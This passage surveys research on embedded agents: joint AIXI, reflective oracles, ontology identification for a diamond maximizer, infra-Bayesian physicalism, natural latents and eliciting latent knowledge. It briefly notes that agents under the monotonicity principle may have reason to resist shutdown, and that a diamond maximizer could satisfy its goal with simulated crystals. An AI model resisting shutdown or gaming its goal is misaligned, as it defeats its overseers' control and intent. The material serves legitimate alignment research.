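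The difference matters most when no hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule still limits how much worse an agent predicts than its best hypothesis, but the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair and an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the more probable hypothesis keeps changing forever. The agent's average loss per toss under the logarithmic score is at most about 0.02 more than the best possible, yet the agent never learns that the coin is fair. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent without a true hypothesis may estimate hidden quantities poorly. Poor estimates are tolerable if the agent only has to forecast a blinking lamp, but they may not be if it has to find the carbon atoms in its model.

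### One prior over actions and percepts

AIXI's hypotheses explain the agent's percepts, each an observation together with its reward, but treat its actions as given. The most direct fix is to use a single Solomonoff prior for the whole record of actions and percepts. Researchers commonly assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis of it and provided one. Their agent, joint AIXI, plans as AIXI does but predicts with this joint prior, so its own actions count as evidence about which hypothesis is true. If one hypothesis gave the latest action a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the action triples the odds of the first over the second before any percept arrives.

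Joint AIXI's planning is harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe. It therefore assigns no probability to the process that produces its actions, and the usual learning guarantees do not apply. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In the simplest environment they could find, each percept is a copy of the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts, multiplied over all turns, falls to zero. This cannot happen with AIXI's own prior, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses. If that hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the product never falls below 1/1,000.

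Solomonoff's prior loses some probability to programs that stop producing output. Rescaling the remaining probabilities on each turn so that they add up to 1 improves the result. The agent then eventually predicts the percepts of any computable deterministic environment almost perfectly, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

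Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave when it chooses its own actions. It may never produce the uncomputable sequences on which its predictions fail. The positive theorem covers predictions only for the actions the agent takes, but to plan well, the agent also needs good predictions for actions it has not tried.

Reflective oracles avoid the original problem because they let the agent's hypotheses describe its own policy. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) completed the 2016 work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, with Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, who had co-written the earlier paper. That paper had concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and had not fully stated or proved a solution for Kalai and Lehrer's Bayesian players. The new proof covers players who repeat a known game and act on their beliefs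 without added exploration.

Wyeth and colleagues also applied their class of strategies to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and others had proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI forecasts its later actions from its past behaviour instead of planning them, and chooses the next action that would be best if the forecast were right. Its forecasts can become accurate only if its actual strategy is among those it considers. Catt and his colleagues had not constructed a class of strategies for which this holds, but the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form one. Self-AIXI loosens AIXI's assumption that it will choose all its future actions by maximizing expected reward, which the commenters on Soares's 2014 post had identified as AIXI's real limit.

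A remaining weakness of the proofs for several agents is that they assume all the agents consult the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can select different equilibria. Suppose two drivers approach each other and only want to avoid a crash. With one oracle both keep left, and with another both keep right. If the drivers consult different oracles, they crash, even though each made the best choice according to their own oracle. Wyeth and colleagues found the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for players in general, but more sensible for a single agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

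### Universes that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025), from a group at Google, combines joint prediction with a prior that contains the agent. Each hypothesis is a whole universe, which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs after each action and each percept. To ensure the true universe can be among the hypotheses, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or their own reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

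One version of the agent plans a few steps ahead and uses its self-model to predict what it will do after that. In principle, it can therefore consider a universe in which an anvil falls on the agent and its later actions are no longer the ones it would have chosen. Whether it avoids the anvil still depends on how much probability it gives to such universes before it has seen one.

Joint prediction also changes how the agent treats a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma from Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the agent believes that the other player will make the same choice as itself with probability q, its expected payoff is 2q for cooperating and q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, for defecting. Cooperating is better whenever q is above 3/4, and for a perfect copy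 q is 1.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior leads to such beliefs without any special assumption. If the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, two unrelated programs of that size take about 2,000, but two copies of the same program take only slightly more than 1,000. A universe with two copies of the agent therefore starts with a much higher probability than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior, beliefs about the agent and beliefs about its environment are never independent, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

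This gives the agent one answer to Soares's question about what would have happened if it had acted differently. The answer is controversial because it treats a choice as evidence about the other player, as evidential decision theory recommends. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, so it recommends defecting even against a copy. The convergence theorem also shows only that these agents learn to do nearly the best they can according to their own beliefs. Further conditions are needed for those beliefs to be right about the actual similarities. For instance, an agent that has always defected has never observed what its copy does when the agent cooperates.

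Meulemans and colleagues connect the theory to foundation models, the large neural networks behind current AI agents. Such a network can also predict a sequence of alternating actions and observations, and it does so without simulating other agents, so it doesn't get stuck in an infinite loop. They note that developers usually use the network only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour using past results. They propose that agents instead use its predictions to plan for a future in which other agents are also learning.

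For now, this connection is an analogy, because the theorems apply to idealized agents that can weigh every computable universe. The formal setting also keeps fixed turns, in which the agent takes one action and then receives one percept, each from a finite list. A hypothesis can represent heat or a damaged memory only through its effects on that sequence. The agent can now predict its own actions, but its designers still decide in advance what counts as an action.

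## 2015 to 2026: goals that must survive a change of world-model

An agent that can model itself still needs a goal about the world. Soares's example was an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI started for work on AI safety, examines that agent in detail. The article sets aside the difficulties of self-reference by giving the agent unlimited computing power, a processor separate from the world and no rivals of its own kind. The programmers still may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents it.

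### Carbon atoms in a quantum world

Suppose programmers know only the physics of 1900. They build a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Each simulation represents an atom by its atomic number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. A short program can then measure the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. To avoid the problem of naturalized induction, the programmers also give the agent a fixed rule for turning each simulated universe into camera images.

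Then the agent sees experiments that call for quantum mechanics, which it cannot adopt because none of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe. The simplest explanation left is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around that computer, and it is unclear what it would do in ours. An agent that believed in quantum universes but valued them all equally would behave the same way, because it too would care only about carbon atoms that are not made of anything else.

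Programming in today's physics would prevent this particular failure, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and something else may underlie them. The trouble could also start before any new discovery in physics. An agent with limited computing power would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings and use atoms only for chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. When the article appeared, nobody had a theory of probability for models with several such levels of description. Having the agent ask its programmers what to do would not solve the problem either, because it must first find them in its model. If it defines a programmer in terms of carbon atoms, that definition fails along with the definition of diamond.

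Arbital describes hypotheses as more promising if they are written in a language that outsiders can read, such as a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how variables influence one another over time. A program could search the network for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for objects structured like the carbon atoms in diamond, with six each of three kinds of parts and bonds to four similar objects in a tetrahedron. The goal would survive if the search still worked after every revision of the model. However, the network might predict the camera images by simulating some other program, which would hide the relevant causes inside that program. The search by structure also requires someone to guess how carbon will look in a model that does not exist yet. The article credits Paul Christiano with identifying another weakness in the search by cause. If the agent can reason about distant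 superintelligences, they could simulate many agents like it and so make anything they like the most probable cause of its observations.

Even a successful search leaves some cases undecided. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. An agent that knew nothing of neutrons never had to decide whether to count it as carbon, and the agent's original goal does not settle the question. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee, which has many of the parts of a human mind, is a person. Translating a goal between models therefore involves some choices about values.

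A critic in the comments thought the toy example had created the problem, since a system that learned from its observations what "programmer" means could presumably relearn the word the same way under a new physics. The critic agreed that it is hard to make agents care about things in the real world, but found this a strange way to describe the difficulty. The objection works against handwritten definitions, which Arbital also rejects, but it replaces them with a learned concept, and somebody then has to show that the concept will keep referring to the right things.

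In a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argued that "ontology identification" covers several problems of different difficulty. Some changes of model only add detail. The easiest of these have a law that equates old terms with new ones, as when heat turns out to be the motion of molecules. Cases are harder when many lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level thing, as different patterns of brain activity can all be pain. The hardest cases are those where a new theory replaces the old concepts altogether, as Einstein's mass replaced Newton's. Other changes concern context. An agent that drives people to work might learn astronomy and conclude that its job is insignificant, or the meaning of "person" might change in society.

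Under this classification, redefining carbon as a nucleus with six protons is fairly easy, while finding a bond in a quantum state is much harder. Pärnpuu concedes that most real cases mix several types. The thesis offers no reliable way for an agent to tell which type it faces, so the classification is more useful to researchers than to the agent.

### Which programs does the universe run?

In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that addresses both naturalized induction and ontology identification. They wanted to do without bridging hypotheses, and Kosoy gave one reason in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian agent describes the world in terms of its observations, so it has to take seriously the hypothesis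 that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black, which adds only a few bits to its description. In terms of particles, a black camera image is a very complicated event, so a law of physics that mentioned it would be extremely complex. But a hypothesis about particles alone doesn't predict what the agent will see.

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's approach to agents whose hypotheses do not include the true world. Such an agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and it judges each plan by the worst distribution in the set. If a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, a ticket that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.4, and so is one that pays 1 on tails. The agent can also have a definite hypothesis about the even-numbered bits of a sequence and none about the odd ones. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too,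 and if these are wrong, it may never learn the pattern in the even ones.

A physicalist hypothesis links the possible states of the physical universe to the possible outputs of programs. For example, if a computer runs a program and displays the result, the number on the screen should match the program's output. Different hypotheses can use different kinds of physical state, such as arrangements of atoms or quantum fields. The agent has to be uncertain about program outputs in the infra-Bayesian sense, without assigning each a fixed probability. If it were already certain that 2 + 2 = 4, every universe would count as running that calculation.

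The bridge transform uses these links to infer which programs the universe runs. Roughly, a universe runs a program if it would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp. The lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.2 if it is 1. If the universe does not run the program, then changing the output must leave the lamp as it is. The weight on "not run, lamp on" therefore cannot exceed either 0.9 or 0.2, and the weight on "not run, lamp off" cannot exceed either 0.1 or 0.8. Writing φ₀ and φ₁ for the lamp's probabilities under the two outputs,

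weight on "not run" ≤ Σ_x min(φ₀(x), φ₁(x)) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The lamp behaves as if, with probability 0.7, it were wired to be on exactly when the program outputs 0. With probability 0.3, it is independent of the program and on two-thirds of the time. The lamp is therefore on with probability 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 when the output is 0 and 0.2 when the output is 1, as required.

With many programs, the transform uses a full list of outputs, y, a physical state, and a set α of lists that this state does not distinguish. It allows any belief that places y in α and passes the lamp test. To pass, the belief must still fit the original hypothesis after one changes y in any way and discards the cases where the new list is outside α.

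The agent finds itself by applying the same test to its own source code, a program that takes the history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. Suppose the agent will raise either its left or its right hand on seeing a red room. If the universe would look different depending on which hand it raises, then the universe runs the agent's code on the input "red room", so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The test also helps with the counting program that made "embed" hard to define. That program would go through the same states whatever the learner output, so nothing suggests it runs the learner.

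The number of copies makes no difference to the agent, so a universe that runs it once on a certain history is equivalent to one that runs it eighty times. Kosoy defends this with the example of a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. It is unclear whether such a computer runs one copy of the agent or two.

### Diamonds as computations

The agent's goal also concerns programs. It tries to minimize a loss that depends only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. Kosoy and Appel considered making the loss depend on physical states, with a map from each hypothesis's states to the objects that matter, much as de Blanc had done. But such a map is another bridging rule, and it has a new form of the towel problem. A hypothesis in which a constant of nature doubles once all paperclips are red would again take too few bits to describe.

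To specify a diamond maximizer, the designers choose any theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as nonrelativistic quantum mechanics, and write programs that simulate it. A history full of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computations that make it up. The goal needs no translation when the agent discovers a deeper physics, because every hypothesis refers to the same programs. Kosoy and Appel worked out the method for cellular automata and left theories with random events as an open problem.

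The drawback is that simulated diamonds count as much as real ones. Kosoy accepts this and told Filan that it can even be liberating, since it no longer matters whether our own world is a simulation. But Soares wanted an agent that produces carbon crystals, and this one could reach its goal by simulating an enormous crystal on a computer, which would be closer to the photograph of smiling people than to what the designers intended.

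### A score for physicalist agents

Kosoy and Appel also define an agent's intelligence. Let G be the agent's code and G* the policy it actually follows. For any policy π, let L(π) be the expected loss if the code's outputs agreed with π, in the worst case that the agent's hypotheses allow. Then

g(G) = −log Pr[ L(π) ≤ L(G*) ],

where π is a policy drawn at random from a fixed baseline. With logarithms to base 2, an agent scores 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as its own. In calculating L(π), the agent takes responsibility only for what its code does after a history that the universe has really run from the beginning. Otherwise it would also have to answer for copies that somebody had started with false memories, and an agent that cannot trust its memory cannot learn.

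The theory supplies two of the three parts that Soares could not specify. The environments are all hypotheses of this kind, and since the bridge transform infers whether a universe runs the agent, nobody has to define "embed" separately. The loss and g provide the score. Kosoy and Appel wanted a simplicity prior for the weights but left a natural definition of one to future work. Kosoy told Filan that it would not be hard to adapt Solomonoff's prior by letting the programs consult an oracle whose answers are uncertain in the infra-Bayesian sense. Kosoy and Appel also had not proved that a physicalist agent learns, which is a more serious gap. The score also compares different outputs of the same code, so it does not show whether a different program could have won the Heating Up game with less heat.

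The commenters who defended AIXI in 2014 could object that none of this is necessary, because AIXI should learn to reason like a physicalist. A physicalist agent that cares only about its own experiences is equivalent to a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior, and Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable prior. Kosoy and Appel reply that the unusual prior contains the agent's own source code, and AIXI has none because it is uncomputable. A computable Cartesian agent does have source code, but it needs a long program to score highly under Solomonoff's prior. If the shortest such program is a million bits long, the physicalist prior starts with a weight of around 2^(−1,000,000).

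Enough data could overcome that handicap, since Solomonoff induction's total loss is bounded. The reply is therefore about how quickly an agent learns, which matters most when mistakes do serious harm. Kosoy and Appel give the example of an agent that must guess a password to earn a reward. Each extra bit in the password adds only one bit to the description of the environment but doubles the number of guesses the agent may need.

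### Running more programs is never worse

In the lamp example, the weight on "not run" could be anything from 0 to 0.3. It can be as low as 0 because the program might affect some detail that the hypothesis leaves out. A description in terms of atoms, for example, could miss computations that one in terms of quantum fields would include. The agent can therefore be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it assumes that any program it dislikes is running whatever it does, so trying to prevent the program gains it nothing. The theory can therefore only represent goals for which running more programs is never worse, a restriction that Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

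For example, an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room must consider seeing both at least as good as seeing just one, and seeing just one at least as good as seeing neither. It follows that destroying everything is the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world full of suffering can never make things worse. Most people would disagree. Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

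Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists, but they also considered that the formalism might be wrong or that one should accept the consequences. They argued that an AI with a monotonic version of a person's goals would usually still act well. It would go wrong mainly if it had to choose between the destruction of everything and something even worse, or if it created several separate worlds, some good and some bad. Their argument is less reassuring about selfish agents, which would treat their own death as the worst outcome and so have a reason to resist shutdown.

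By April 2025, Kosoy had removed the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform, so an agent can now want a program not to run. The transform starts from the possibilities in which the physical world contains as little information as possible about programs, so it treats a program as not running unless the hypothesis requires it to be. In the lamp example, the weight on "not run" becomes exactly 0.3. If the lamp were on half the time whatever the output, the weight would be 1.

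A drawback of the new transform is that narrowing a hypothesis can add possibilities as well as remove them. If an agent knows nothing about a program's output or its connection to physics, the transform implies that nothing runs the program. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that something runs it. Kosoy also thinks that part of the old principle still limits learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that it is not. The largest gap in the theory was still the lack of a proof that physicalist agents learn.

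### Finding and learning a translation

Physicalist agents avoid translating between world-models by assigning value only to programs. *Natural Latents* (2025) instead studies when a translation must exist between the world-models of two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is natural if the parts of the observations are independent of each other once its value is known, and each part is enough to determine that value. The material of a crystal roughly meets both conditions. We can identify the material from either half of the crystal, and once we know it, the remaining details of one half give us little information about the other.

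Suppose the second agent has no concept of a material but has some other variable that makes the two halves independent. Both halves still reveal the same material. If the material could vary while the second agent's variable stayed fixed, the halves would vary together and so would not be independent. The material must therefore be a function of the second agent's variable. The theorems in *Natural Latents* also hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately. The result supports Soares's intuition that a good model of a world with diamonds contains something that corresponds to them. But the function may be hard to find, and the result covers a new physical theory only to the extent that the theory agrees with the old one about the relevant observations.

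One way to look for such a function is to train it on examples. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed this problem in its work on eliciting latent knowledge. In its example, a neural network predicts what a vault's cameras will show, and a second program, the reporter, uses the network's internal calculations to answer whether a diamond is still in the vault. The reporter is trained on examples labeled by people, who can label only the easy cases.

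One response to the center argued that no automatic method could guarantee success. Suppose a method always produced a reporter that never wrongly answers yes and correctly answers yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones. One could add the new cases to the training data and repeat the process. If it never got stuck before covering every case, the final reporter would be right about all of them. Some of those cases depend on human values. A mirror-image diamond is still a diamond, but a dog whose molecules had been mirrored would look healthy and then starve because it could not digest ordinary food. Labels for easy, factual cases don't seem to contain the information needed to treat the two differently. Critics replied that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases and still be useful, since in many cases the diamond is clearly in the vault but people cannot tell. The argument's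 proponents had not formally proved impossibility or shown that the repeated process would reach every case. The argument also relies on reporters that never make a mistake. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing an error, only about 37% of attempts would get through 100 rounds without one.
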